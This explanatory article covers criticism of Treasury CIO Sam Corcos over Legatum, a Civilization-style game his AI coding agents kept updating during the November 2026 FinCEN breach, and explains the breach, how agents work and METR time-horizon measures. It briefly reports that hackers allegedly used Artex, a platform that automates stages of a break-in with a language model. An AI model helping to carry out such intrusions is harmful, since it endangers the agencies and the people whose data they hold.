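# Criticism of Treasury technology chief Sam Corcos over a game built by AI agents during the FinCEN breach

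## Who is Sam Corcos, and what was he criticized for?

Sam Corcos is the chief information officer (CIO) of the United States Treasury Department, responsible for the department's information technology and its security. In November 2026, journalists and then many people online criticized him over *Legatum*, a computer game he was building in public with the help of AI programs. The game kept receiving updates while the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau that collects and analyses reports of suspected financial crime, dealt with a break-in to its computer systems. Critics took the updates as a sign that Corcos was neglecting his job. He replied that the computers were doing the work on their own.

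Corcos drew criticism less than three days after releasing *Legatum*. He put out the first public version on Sunday, November 22, at about 10:30 a.m. Washington time, based on the hour given in *米財務省CIOがAIで作るCiv風4X「Legatum」 ブラウザで無料* (2026), an article on the Japanese gaming site 2game.info. On the evening of Tuesday, November 24, FinCEN announced on its filing website that it was investigating a "cybersecurity incident" and had taken some systems offline. That night Catherine Rampell, a journalist at the political outlet The Bulwark, wrote on X that Corcos appeared to have spent three days on the game "instead of working on this major Treasury database cyber breach". *Treasury CIO's Civ Clone Shipped 60 Updates During the FinCEN Hack* (2026), from the technology news site Novaknown, quotes the post. Her three days went back to the game's release, but FinCEN had announced the incident only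 hours before she posted.

Press coverage followed on Wednesday morning, when the technology site 404 Media published Koebler's *Treasury CIO Is Vibe Coding a 'Civilization' Clone During Treasury Department Hack* (2026) at 7:05. Later articles tended to credit 404 Media with the story, though the gaming site Kotaku had put up Parker's *As The U.S. Treasury Is Targeted By A Cybersecurity Attack* (2026) about five minutes earlier. By Friday, Rampell had taken the complaint from X to a Bulwark video program, according to Raw Story's *'Absolutely terrifying' mindset running Treasury tech laid bare by massive hack* (2026).

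### Corcos's career and posts

Before joining the government, Corcos co-founded Levels, a glucose-monitoring company backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In an ethics filing on the news organization ProPublica's page *Samuel Corcos*, he listed himself as the company's chief executive and a board member since June 2019. He valued his stake at between $25 million and $50 million. He also declared that he planned to continue his employment with Levels when the Trump administration picked him for the Treasury post. The filing gives no hours for that work and does not show whether he was still running the company in November 2026.

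Corcos joined the Treasury in March 2025 as a special adviser on behalf of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting initiative that Elon Musk backed. He first targeted the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the Treasury's tax-collecting bureau, particularly its spending on operating, maintaining and modernizing its computers. On Fox News that month, he complained that the government could not perform basic tax collection "without paying a toll to all these contractors". He also sought access to government data and helped plan an IRS hackathon, an intensive programming event meant to give the agency's systems a single common interface. He said then that he had committed to six months in Washington, but he had been there for twenty months when the breach occurred.

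Corcos was promoted to chief information officer (CIO) of the Treasury in May 2025. FedScoop, a trade publication that covers federal technology, first reported the news in *DOGE rep Sam Corcos is Treasury's new chief information officer, source says*. Its source, one person inside the department, said Corcos had appeared as CIO at a meeting of bureau CIOs. Treasury's web page *Chief Information Officer (CIO) Leadership* has since confirmed the report and lists him at the top. His full title is Deputy Assistant Secretary for Information Systems and Chief Information Officer.

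The office he took over had been losing its leaders. Tony Arcadi, the previous permanent CIO, had left earlier in 2025. FedScoop had reported a week before that Arcadi's replacement, Jeff King, was also leaving, along with the chief technology officer and the chief information security officer. A recent round of cuts at the IRS had removed about 50 technology executives. Four of the seven officials the Treasury Department now lists under Corcos are serving in an acting capacity, including Edward Borrego, who runs cybersecurity operations.

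Koebler calls Corcos a leading "AI evangelist" within the administration, and Landymore (2026), in *Top Treasury Official Is Too Busy Vibe Coding a Crappy Video Game*, credits him with "spearheading" the spread of AI across the government. In April 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Department Wants Access to Anthropic's Mythos*, which relays a Bloomberg story, Corcos hoped to obtain the Mythos model within days so that his technology team could use it to hunt for vulnerabilities. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, was then releasing Mythos to a limited number of institutions and had warned that it might be able to power cyberattacks if companies did not test it against their own systems and build defenses.

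The request was awkward because the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk earlier that year, and the company was fighting the label in court. It was also urgent. A week earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell had summoned Wall Street leaders to a meeting about the same model. Around then, Corcos discussed the technology with the Treasury's cybersecurity team and told staff to be ready for threats from powerful AI systems. This account of Corcos's actions comes from a single unnamed source. If it is right, he was alert to AI-assisted attacks seven months before the breach. Nothing public connects his warning to the breach, since FinCEN had not explained how the intruders got in as of Novaknown's article of November 27.

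In August 2026 his responsibilities grew again. The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the federal government's property and purchasing, gave him three acting posts on top of the Treasury job, as Will (2026), in *DOGE alum, Treasury CIO Corcos adds three GSA jobs to his portfolio*, reported on August 24:

- acting director of Technology Transformation Services, the unit that builds and runs digital services for other agencies
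- acting deputy commissioner of the Federal Acquisition Service, the purchasing arm
- acting assistant commissioner of Login.gov, the account that members of the public use to sign in to many federal websites

Two officials had been doing part of this work before him. Greg Barbaccia had led Technology Transformation Services since February, and Greg Hogan had overseen Login.gov since April.

Earlier leaders of the agency's technology unit had also held several offices at once. Barbaccia had led the unit while serving as federal CIO, and his predecessor, Thomas Shedd, had been both director and deputy commissioner, according to GSA's *Greg Barbaccia Appointed Acting Director of the Technology Transformation Services*. Corcos was doing the acting director's job by September 24, when Will (2026), in *Some GSA tech workers may be reassigned, given option to leave agency*, reported on an email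 in which he explained a plan to reassign some of the agency's technology staff. Novaknown counts four senior posts that Corcos held at the time of the breach. That count assumes he had kept all three GSA jobs since August, but the September email confirms only one of them, two months before the breach.

### The game

*Legatum* is a free 4X (explore, expand, exploit, exterminate) strategy game that runs in a web browser and openly imitates *Civilization VI*, a commercial game from the studio Firaxis. GamesRadar+'s *US Treasury official using Claude to create a Civilization clone* quotes the readme, the introductory text on the project's front page, as calling the game "Familiar on purpose". The readme disclaims any connection with Firaxis and does not mention the Treasury. Players pick one of eleven factions, from Rome and the Mongols to Switzerland, found cities on a map of hexagons, and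 work through 45 technologies and nine historical eras. They compete for victory points from sources such as rival capitals and world wonders, and someone playing alone wins by holding ten points for ten turns. A game takes three to six hours. The main difference from *Civilization* is that all players, human or computer, give orders at the same time and the game resolves them together, so nobody waits for a turn. The project is open source, so anyone may read and reuse the code, and AI produced all of the art. The game was clearly unfinished in late November, with no navies and no way to carry old saved games over to new versions of the rules. In a tally of 2,112 matches between computer players, Egypt won 21.4% of the time and Rome 2.3%. 2game.info, which gives the fullest description of the game, warns that the browser version sends records of each match, without player names, back to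 the project and has no setting to stop this.

### The software terms

Most of what the public knows about Corcos's part in *Legatum* comes from records that programmers use and other people rarely see. Readers need to know a few terms to understand them.

An AI coding agent is a language model that edits files, runs programs and acts on the results over many steps toward a goal. Unlike a chatbot, which returns code and then waits for the next question, an agent can run the code, read the error message, fix the fault and continue, sometimes for hours without a person stepping in. Corcos used two agents, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex.

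Vibe coding, the phrase in nearly every headline about the affair, means telling an AI what software to make and letting it write the code. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison uses the term in its original, stricter sense, in which the person never looks at the code. Journalists applied the looser sense to *Legatum*. Under either definition, the person mainly gives instructions, which can take a minute or a whole day.

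Building games with AI agents was a new hobby when Corcos took it up. In *The October inflection point for vibe game development*, Willison (2026) writes that October was when agents became able to produce games that were fun to play. He singles out Claude Opus 5.5, which Corcos later said did most of the work on *Legatum*, for its progress in 3D modelling, music and game design. Willison made four games that he enjoyed in a few weeks. At one stage he simply told the model to make a game "a LOT more fun", and it did. A working strategy game was therefore less remarkable in November 2026 than it would have been a year earlier, and weaker evidence that Corcos, who had a demanding day job, had spent long evenings at a keyboard.

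The records are on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share their projects. Corcos keeps the *Legatum* repository, which holds the game's files and the full history of changes to them, under his personal account. Anybody can open it, so reporters could watch the game change while they wrote about it.

A commit is one recorded change to a repository, with a time and a named author. One commit from just after midnight on November 25 is titled "Music by era, the Aztecs' own music, the sea, and gunpowder-age battle sounds". An agent can make commits through its user's account at any hour, so the name and time do not prove that the person was at the keyboard, though some readers treated them as a record of working hours.

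Changes usually reach the finished project through a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes, often made up of several commits. It becomes part of the project when somebody merges it. The practice developed on teams, where one programmer proposes changes and another checks them, but agents can do both. Novaknown counted about 60 merged pull requests in *Legatum* in the 32 hours or so after FinCEN's notice, which would be extraordinary for one person writing code by hand but not for a group of agents. Each request has its own page with a written description, and Koebler found an instruction that Corcos had written to Claude in his own words on one of these pages.

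An issue is a public post on a project's GitHub page that reports a fault or suggests an idea. Normally, anyone with a GitHub account can open one on a public project, and the owner can answer it and close it. During the week of the breach, people who had no interest in the game opened issues to reach Corcos. Landymore quotes one who wrote, in the space for a proposed solution, "Delete this repo [repository] and fix the security issues at the Treasury Department". A reply from Corcos's account, signed "Generated by Claude Code", closed the issue as off-topic.

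## What happened at FinCEN, and what stopped working?

FinCEN had two problems in November 2026. Intruders got into some of its computers, and many banks lost their usual way of sending it reports. FinCEN has confirmed both but has not said whether the break-in caused the reporting failure. The distinction between the two problems matters for judging Corcos because the reporting failure began four days before he released *Legatum*, while FinCEN has given no date for the break-in.

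### How a suspicious activity report reaches investigators

The Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) of 1970 requires banks, credit unions, brokerages, casinos and other financial businesses to report certain transactions to the government. *FinCEN investigates cybersecurity incident, takes systems offline* (Otto, 2026) describes the act as the backbone of American policy against money laundering.

A bank files a currency transaction report when a customer moves a large amount of cash, even if nothing looks wrong. It files a suspicious activity report when its staff have looked at a customer's transactions and suspect a crime. That report describes who was involved, what moved and why it seemed suspicious, and the bank generally has 30 days to file it after first detecting the facts.

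The report goes to FinCEN through BSA E-Filing, the bureau's filing website, and then into a database. FinCEN shares the information with law enforcement agencies and uses it to support criminal, tax and national security investigations. One report may prove very little on its own, but it can become useful later, when an investigator searches for a name and finds that another bank has noticed a different part of the same scheme.

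The act forbids anyone to disclose a suspicious activity report, or information that would reveal that one exists, so customers are not supposed to learn that a bank has reported them. In September, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Treasury bureau that supervises national banks, restated the ban with FinCEN and three other regulators to clarify what banks may tell customers about transactions that look fraudulent (OCC, 2026). A thief who took such reports from FinCEN could warn the suspects named in them, or embarrass customers whom a bank had wrongly suspected.

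A small institution can enter its reports on the website one at a time. Large institutions use batch filing, in which one file carries many reports, and they can automate it through a channel called Secure Data Transfer Mode (SDTM). SDTM can fail while the website still works. A bank that depends on SDTM then has to switch to filing through the website, and at worst its staff must type in by hand what software used to send.

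### From the outage to the breach notice

Companies that provide filing services said automated batch submissions stopped on Wednesday, November 18. The news site The Deep Dive reported their complaints, and *US Treasury's FinCEN takes systems offline after a cybersecurity incident* (Constantin, 2026) relayed them. On Friday, November 20, FinCEN posted an alert about a disruption to SDTM. Corcos released his game that Sunday, four days after the outage began and two days after FinCEN publicly acknowledged it. These dates don't show what he or anyone else at the Treasury knew about intruders at the time.

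On Tuesday, November 24, FinCEN posted a notice in a banner at the top of the BSA E-Filing website. It said the incident had "resulted in unauthorized access to a limited subset of its systems" (ABC News, *Treasury's FinCEN says 'cybersecurity incident' includes 'unauthorized access' of some systems*, 2026). FinCEN added that it had taken some systems offline "as a proactive measure". The website still worked, but FinCEN warned there that some services might be unavailable. Banks with urgent information for law enforcement could call FinCEN's Financial Institutions Hotline, which the disruption had not affected.

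The outage of November 18 may have been the first sign of the break-in, but other sequences fit the public facts equally well. The intruders may have damaged SDTM, or FinCEN may have found them and shut the channel down itself. SDTM may also have failed for an unrelated reason, in which case the intrusion could have begun weeks before the outage or several days into it. FinCEN's later order on deadlines uses November 18 only to decide which filers get extra time.

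### What the intruders reached and what FinCEN switched off

The notice covers both systems that the intruders entered and systems that FinCEN turned off as a precaution. FinCEN has not listed either group, so it is unclear how much they overlap, and a service that went offline on November 24 may never have been breached.

Markovic (2026), in *US agency tracking money laundering is latest casualty*, inferred from the deadline order that SDTM was probably down, along with two other services. Companies use one to file beneficial ownership reports, which tell FinCEN who really owns or controls a company. People use the other to update a FinCEN Identifier, a number that stands in for a person's details in those reports. The inference is sensible because FinCEN had little reason to extend deadlines for services that worked, but it can only identify services that failed, not where the intruders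 went.

A FinCEN spokesperson said investigators had so far found no evidence of a breach of the Bank Secrecy Act database or the beneficial ownership database, according to *Treasury's FinCEN takes systems offline after cybersecurity incident* (Greig, 2026), an article on the security news site The Record. The spokesperson also said the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend federal networks, were taking part in the investigation.

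That is the most reassuring thing FinCEN has said, but it is a very early finding. Greig published it the day after the notice, and "no evidence" at that stage is weaker than a conclusion that nobody got in. The assurance also applies only to the databases. Reports exist elsewhere too, including in the files banks use to send them to FinCEN, and the spokesperson's statement, as Greig gives it, does not mention those.

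Public statements and press accounts up to November 26 support the following picture:

| Part of FinCEN | Was it working? | Did intruders reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| BSA E-Filing website | Yes, with some services possibly unavailable | Not disclosed |
| SDTM, the automated batch channel | Disrupted from November 18 | Not disclosed |
| Beneficial ownership filing and FinCEN Identifier updates | Probably disrupted, on Markovic's reading | Not disclosed |
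| Bank Secrecy Act and beneficial ownership databases | Not disclosed | No evidence so far, according to FinCEN |
| Financial Institutions Hotline | Yes | Not disclosed |

### The new deadline

FinCEN issued Order FIN-2026-R002 on the same day as the breach notice. The order gives certain filers until December 30 to submit anything due between November 18 and December 29. It covers financial institutions that were using SDTM as of November 18, companies that owe a beneficial ownership report, and people who must update a FinCEN Identifier. A bank that never used SDTM gets no extra time for its suspicious activity reports, presumably because FinCEN expected it to keep using the website.

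The extra time the order allows depends on a report's original due date. A report due on November 18 can arrive six weeks late, while one due on December 29 can arrive only one day late. Banks usually have 30 days to file after first noticing suspicious activity, so FinCEN might not receive some reports until about ten weeks after a bank noticed it.

In the order, FinCEN described the problem as "a service disruption that is hindering filers' ability to adhere to reporting obligations". The Deep Dive pointed out that FinCEN did not mention a cyberattack there. The timing suggests a link, since FinCEN announced the extension together with the breach. But two days later, Constantin reported that FinCEN had not said whether the intrusion caused the outages.

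The order changes filing dates but not banks' other anti-money-laundering duties. Banks must still monitor transactions for signs of crime, so those that could not file were likely to accumulate finished reports.

They also needed reassurance from their own supervisors, who examine them for compliance and have parallel reporting rules. On Wednesday, November 25, while updates to *Legatum* continued, the OCC, the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation and the National Credit Union Administration promised not to take action against institutions that missed reports because of the disruption, or to cite the missed reports as violations of law, according to Newsroom America's *US Bank Regulators Pledge No Enforcement Over BSA Reporting Failures* (2026). The promise is conditional and covers only what FinCEN's own relief covers. But the four agencies agreed in advance to accept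 any later changes to that relief, so FinCEN could extend it without waiting for a new statement from them.

The main harm to investigators is delay. Otto notes that late filings can slow the flow of information to federal authorities. The hotline helps when a bank already knows a case is urgent, but it does much less for an ordinary report whose importance becomes clear only when someone compares it with another. Neither Otto nor Greig says how many reports the outage held up, so the size of the harm is unclear.

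### What FinCEN had not disclosed

According to accounts published on November 25 and 26, FinCEN had not said how the intruders got in, how long they had access, who they were, or whether they took or altered any data. Altering data would pose a separate danger from stealing it, because investigators could lose a lead if someone deleted or changed a report.

No hackers had claimed responsibility when Greig wrote. He notes that US authorities had accused Chinese state-backed groups of breaching the Treasury several times in 2024 and 2025. In the 2024 case, intruders accessed computers used by Janet Yellen, then Treasury secretary, and her deputy, Adewale Adeyemo. Prosecutors later charged twelve Chinese nationals, including two officers of China's Ministry of Public Security. This history makes China an obvious suspect, but it is not evidence of who entered FinCEN's systems in 2026. The Treasury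 also had serious breaches before Corcos joined in March 2025.

These gaps limit both the case against Corcos and any defense of him. Outsiders cannot tell whether a decision he made, or work he left undone, helped the intruders get in until FinCEN explains how they did it. They also need dates from FinCEN to tell whether the intruders were still inside while his agents were building the game.

### Other federal breaches that month

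FinCEN was one of several federal agencies dealing with intruders in November 2026. Days before FinCEN's notice, the FBI said it was investigating a breach involving a database of fugitives used by law enforcement agencies across the country. The Department of Agriculture took several systems offline after a breach. Earlier in the year, there were breaches at the departments of Defense, Transportation and Justice, among others, and a cyberattack disrupted the federal bankruptcy courts in October.

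The FBI and the Department of Agriculture were also breached, and Corcos did not run their networks, so it is less likely that something peculiar to his leadership explains the FinCEN breach. The attacks on other agencies do not clear him, though, because they also gave every federal CIO reason to check their own systems.

The closest parallel is a breach of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies. The New York Times reported it on the day of FinCEN's notice and said the hackers had exposed some unclassified information. Otto identifies the target as a system for analyzing open-source intelligence, or information from public sources. Press reports cited by Greig allege that the hackers relied on Artex, a Chinese platform that automates several stages of a break-in and works with any language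 model the user chooses. Greig does not connect Artex to the FinCEN breach, and Otto writes that it is unclear whether the CIA and FinCEN incidents are related.

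## How do AI agents build a game like Legatum?

AI agents build a game by repeatedly picking a change, writing it, testing it and adding it to the project. Once a person starts this process, software can perform every step. This automation made it possible to add nearly two finished changes an hour to the *Legatum* repository after FinCEN announced its breach. A person can step in at almost any point, as Corcos did when he wanted a new unit for Egypt.

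### What turns a language model into an agent

A coding agent consists of a language model and a second program called a scaffold. The model only produces text, so the scaffold opens the files and runs the tests specified in that text, then returns the results to the model. The agent stops when the model's output indicates that the task is complete, or when it reaches a limit on time or money. Claude Code and Codex are products of this kind.

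A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so during a long job the scaffold keeps replacing the older part of the record with a summary. An agent that starts a new job usually remembers nothing of the last one, so programmers write a file of standing instructions that every agent reads first. *Legatum*'s file, CLAUDE.md, is public, according to Novaknown. Any rule that Corcos put in it would guide agents on later jobs without his having to repeat it.

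On a bigger project, one model can act as an orchestrator, splitting a goal into tasks, assigning them to other agents, checking their work and deciding what to do next. Corcos said Claude Opus 5.5 mostly did this job on *Legatum*, running repeated loops.

### Legatum's tools

Claude and Codex wrote most of the code, but the published accounts do not show how Corcos divided the work between them. Most of the art came from OpenAI's image models through ChatGPT. Scripts in the repository draw the icons and heraldry, according to the readme that GamesRadar+ quotes. An agent can therefore make a new icon by writing more code. The ChatGPT images may have taken more of Corcos's attention, since people often use ChatGPT by hand, though an agent can operate it too.

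The project tests its balance by having computer players fight each other. The tally that put Egypt far ahead of Rome is dated the day of the game's release. 2game.info notes that both factions received special objectives after that tally, so it describes a version of the game that soon changed. An agent can adjust a faction's strengths, run another few thousand matches and compare the results unattended, but someone still has to decide how even the factions should be. Win rates also don't show whether a unit is boring, which was roughly Corcos's complaint about Egypt's old unit.

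The browser version also sends back records of human players' matches, including their orders, their scores and how fast the game ran. The project may use these records to train or test AI. Copies built from the game's source code don't send any data.

### One change, from request to merge

One of the pull requests Novaknown found is titled "Breakable Walls (rules 62): a Walls bar that never regrows, Civ-style". It apparently gives city walls a strength bar that attackers can wear down permanently. The steps below use this change to illustrate how agents generally work, but they don't document how *Legatum*'s agents made it.

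1. The work starts with a goal. Corcos might have typed a request for walls like those in *Civilization*. Alternatively, he might have told the orchestrating model to bring the game closer to *Civilization VI* and left it to notice the walls. A person has to supply the broad aim but not each task.
2. The orchestrating model divides up the work. One agent might rewrite the combat rules while another adds the bar to the screen. The computer players also need to learn that a damaged wall is worth attacking again. A cautious owner can ask to approve the plan before anyone writes code.
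3. The agents edit the code and test it. A sensible test would damage a wall, end the turn and check that the wall had not recovered. If an older rule heals every part of a city between turns, the test fails, and the agent has to find that rule and exempt the walls. This step needs no person at all.
4. Next come simulated matches. Permanent damage favors attackers, so a warlike faction might start winning too often. Agents can measure that and correct it. Whether sieges have become more enjoyable is a question for somebody who plays the game.
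5. An agent opens a pull request, and a second agent can review it for mistakes. The owner may insist on approving every request personally, or may give the agents permission to merge their own work.
6. After the merge, the orchestrating model chooses another task and the loop begins again. The "62" in the title is presumably a version number for the rules. If so, it fits 2game.info's warning that old saved games do not carry over when the rules change.

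At a minimum, a person must start the agents, pay for them and give them access to the repository. An owner who also approves plans, plays test versions and reads pull requests could easily spend all day on the same project.

### How hard a task agents could finish by late 2026

The best-known measure of what agents can do alone comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that the model is predicted to complete half the time. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt software tasks and times them, then runs each AI agent six times on every task. Agents generally fail more often on longer tasks, so METR estimates the time horizon by fitting a curve to the agent's success rates across task lengths.

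GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but its results varied a lot between tasks of similar length. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

By November 2026, the best public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, up from about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported this for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and found that horizons were doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

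The horizon measures how difficult a task is. METR explicitly rejects reading it as the time an agent can work alone, so it doesn't mean Corcos could leave his agents unattended for 27 hours. When agents can do a task, they typically finish it several times faster than people do. METR also doesn't count many small jobs as one big one, so a thousand separate one-hour math problems are still one-hour tasks.

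*Legatum* looks more like the pile of small jobs. New music for the Aztecs does not depend on breakable walls, so a failure at one need not spoil the other. Agents could keep such a project moving all night with a horizon much shorter than 27 hours if they, or the tests, caught most of their mistakes. They would struggle more with work that affects the whole game, such as redesigning its economy.

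The exact number of hours is also uncertain. METR's original method treats the average time of successful human attempts as exact, even where few people tried a task or none finished it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with that uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons were less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the same held for the newer tasks, a measured 27 hours could be anywhere from about 12 to 62.

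A more serious objection is that METR's standard tasks are tidier than real work, with clear instructions and answers a computer can mark. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, took METR-style horizons estimated from models' general benchmark scores and compared them with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's real-world figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks it gave them that would take a person two to four hours.

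METR's November update included some messier tasks, and the models did badly at them. One task was to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

A program can check some parts of a strategy game, such as whether a wall regrows, but judging whether the game is worth six hours of a player's time takes taste. If agents were weak anywhere on *Legatum*, it was probably in that judgment, where a person's comments would also have been most useful.

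### Two card games, tested by hand

A test from March 2026 comes closer to Corcos's project. A METR researcher looking for a task too hard for current agents asked Claude Opus 4.6 to recreate two commercial card games, *Slay the Spire* and *Balatro*. METR (2026) reports that it produced mostly playable versions of both.

He had made the job easier. The games were text-only, ran in a terminal, and included only one starting character or deck. Both originals are turn-based and have clear rules that fans have documented at length online. The model worked in a simple loop of actions, with internet access and an allowance of 60 million tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes. It used about 26 million tokens on *Slay the Spire*, which cost around $20, and 4.4 million on *Balatro*, which cost about $6.

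The researcher then played each game for roughly two hours. Combat in *Slay the Spire* felt very close to the original, and he could reach and beat the final boss, though he cheated to get there faster. The map was clumsy and did not show clearly which points connected. Many events were missing, and some special items did nothing. In *Balatro*, the scoring mostly worked, and he was surprised that several intricate card effects were right. But the shop sold two vouchers instead of one, and some item descriptions could not be read in full.

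Some of the faults were his own, such as a *Balatro* mechanic that the agent never built because he had left it out of the instructions. He had also thrown away the first attempt at that game because its menus were too awkward, then written clearer instructions and started again. The agent needed no help during the run, but somebody had to say precisely what to build and notice what was wrong.

The researcher estimated that the same work would take him two to eight weeks, though some colleagues thought a person could do it faster. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a very wide margin of error (5.3 to 66 hours). The model therefore completed a far longer job than its time horizon would suggest, at least if one accepts a rough result. It probably helped that a card game breaks down into many small rules. The researcher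 had no strict scoring scheme, so "mostly playable" was his own judgment.

The full games turned out worse. When he asked for every feature, the resulting *Slay the Spire* had obvious flaws in how players progress, and the interface of *Balatro* was so broken that the game was unplayable. In July, he examined the simpler *Slay the Spire* again and found moderate problems that he had missed in March. He wrote that models often make things that look good initially but "look worse and worse upon deeper examination".

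*Legatum* has several of the features that made those games manageable. It is turn-based, has explicit rules, and copies a famous game that players have described in great detail. It is larger than the card games and has graphics, but Corcos had a newer model and could keep correcting the game after release. The July findings are a reason to be cautious about praise from people who played the game for an afternoon.

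### How often people step in

Other game makers describe working very differently. Christoph Salge built a browser game with Opus 5.5 in November, the same month that Corcos released his. According to *Escape from Earth* (Salge, 2026), he gave the model a three-page idea from 2005 and had a playable game 17 minutes later. After watching a friend play it, he decided that it was too easy and asked for more conflict, which took the model another 10 minutes to add. For the third version, he first worked out a longer design with Claude, which the model then built in half an hour. The model worked for just under an hour in total, and Salge came up with his ideas between builds.

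The maker of *Core Warden*, an action game for Android tablets, set up agents to work overnight. *Hello World* (2026) describes a Claude agent that vets the list of proposed tasks each evening and another that works on the most urgent approved tasks at night, often opening two or three pull requests. The human "steers the vision". *Legatum* had as many pull requests in an hour or two as *Core Warden* had in a night, so Corcos must have run more agents or run them for longer.

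*Tribune's Last Stand, a browser-based Warhammer 40K vertical slice* describes a game built with Opus 4.7, an earlier Claude model. The developer admired the model's coding but found that it needed constant supervision to prevent "architectural drift", in which a program's structure gradually loses coherence as new pieces are added. Menus and other parts of the interface were especially troublesome. He ended up laying out the game's maps himself because that was faster.

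These are hobbyists' accounts of their own projects, and none of them counted how many times a person stepped in. Koebler, who criticized how Corcos used his agents, agrees that newer models can often work for hours or days with little human involvement. How often people intervene seems to depend heavily on how good a result they want and how much they enjoy tinkering. Someone working as Salge did would return to the keyboard every 10 to 30 minutes, while *Core Warden*'s maker could leave the agents a list of tasks overnight.

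## How much of the work did Corcos do himself?

Corcos personally gave his agents at least some direction around the night FinCEN announced the breach. The public log does not show whether that took him five minutes or many hours, because agents did most of the work it records.

Rampell wrote on November 24 that Corcos "appears to have spent the past three days" on the game "instead of working on" the breach. The log of changes to *Legatum* is relevant only to how much time he spent on the game. Even a perfect record of those hours would not show what he did about FinCEN during the rest of the day. The period since the game's release on Sunday morning was also closer to two and a half days than three, and part of it was on a weekend.

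Rampell had hedged her claim with "appears". *US Treasury information chief spent three days vibecoding Civilization game clone* (Borja, 2026), a Tom's Hardware article published the next morning, stated it as fact in its headline. Rampell later softened part of her claim. According to Raw Story, she said on her video program later that week that she did not think Corcos had been up all night, since he was outsourcing the coding. But she also said that while she looked at his GitHub page, "he was literally like choosing theme music". Her original post had said that "his Claude code" was adding the music. The post is closer to the evidence, since the press accounts quote no instruction from Corcos about music.

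When the economist Alex Tabarrok asked about the game on X, Corcos replied, "The computers are doing it on their own," adding that it was mostly Opus 5.5 "orchestrating a bunch of iterative loops". The post's identification number, which encodes the time of posting, dates the reply to 12:17 a.m. Washington time on Wednesday, November 25. In the reply as Novaknown quotes it, Corcos does not say how many hours he spent on the game or mention the breach.

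### The pace of updates

Novaknown counted 114 merged pull requests from November 22 to 24 and 60 more from the start of November 25 to 7:38 a.m. on November 26. The later count uses UTC, which is five hours ahead of Washington, so it began at 7 p.m. on Tuesday in Washington, about when FinCEN posted its notice. Novaknown places the notice only in "the evening", so a few of the 60 may have been merged before it.

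Over three full days, 114 merges is an average of 38 a day. The true rate was probably higher, because the first day may be a partial one. Corcos released the game at about 15:30 UTC that day. If all 114 merges came after that, the rate was about 48 a day over 56.5 hours. The next 60 merges took 31 hours and 38 minutes, a rate of about 45 a day. The pace after the notice was therefore between 20% faster and 6% slower than before, depending on when the first merge happened. Novaknown calls it the project's usual pace, which seems fair.

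The agents merged a change every 32 minutes on average from Tuesday evening, through Wednesday's working day, to 2:38 a.m. on Thursday. This steady pace fits what Corcos told Tabarrok. Someone writing the game by hand would have had to slow down if a crisis took up his time.

However, the pace would also have been steady if Corcos had spent the same four hours a day on the game before and after the notice, or if he had ignored the breach entirely. The log rules out the possibility that he dropped the game and the work stopped with him, but it does not show which of the other explanations is correct.

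The notice is also a poor marker of when the crisis began. The automated filing channel had been failing since November 18, and FinCEN must have found the intruders before it told the public about them. Nobody has disclosed when Corcos learned of the break-in. The comparison is reasonable if he learned of it on Tuesday afternoon, but if he knew by the weekend, all 174 merges happened after he knew, and there is no earlier period to compare them with.

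The total also doesn't show how the work was spread out. Sixty merges in 32 hours could mean about two an hour around the clock or forty in one long evening. Press accounts give a few specific times. Agents added the Aztec music just after midnight on Wednesday, and Koebler watched new updates arrive while writing the article he published at 7:05 that morning. 2game.info noted another change shortly after 4 a.m. on Thursday in Japan, just after 2 p.m. on Wednesday in Washington. Activity at such different hours suggests that the agents kept working whether or not Corcos was awake or in a meeting. An hour-by-hour count, which anyone could make from the public repository, would test this better than any daily rate.

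### The Egyptian Chariot Archer

The best evidence that Corcos worked on the game himself is pull request 142, which gave Egypt a new special unit. Koebler found an instruction to Claude there in Corcos's words: "I like Chariot archers for egypt, their current special unit is lame." The same page records that Corcos personally approved four design points for the unit on Wednesday, November 25, according to *Treasury’s CIO Is Vibe Coding a ‘Civilization’ Clone During a Cybersecurity Crisis*, Dellinger's (2026) article for the technology site Gizmodo. Neither reporter lists the four points, which may have covered such things as the unit's range, cost and strength.

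The approvals are better evidence of Corcos's involvement than the joke about the old unit, which takes ten seconds to type. To approve a design, he presumably had to read a proposal and answer it, so he probably turned to the game at least twice for this one change. But he may not have had the idea himself. "I like" could be a reply to a list of options from Claude, and Egypt's special unit in *Civilization VI* is also a chariot archer, so an agent told to imitate that game could easily have suggested it.

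Novaknown reported his instruction alongside the statistic that Egypt was "already winning 21.4% of simulated games". Equally strong factions would each win about 9% of games if all eleven played in every match, or 12.5% in matches of eight players. Egypt was well above both figures, so Corcos seems to have been improving a faction that didn't need help.

That conclusion is uncertain. The tally predates Egypt's special objectives, so the faction may have been weaker or stronger by the time of the change. The Chariot Archer also replaced an existing unit, and a more interesting unit can be less powerful.

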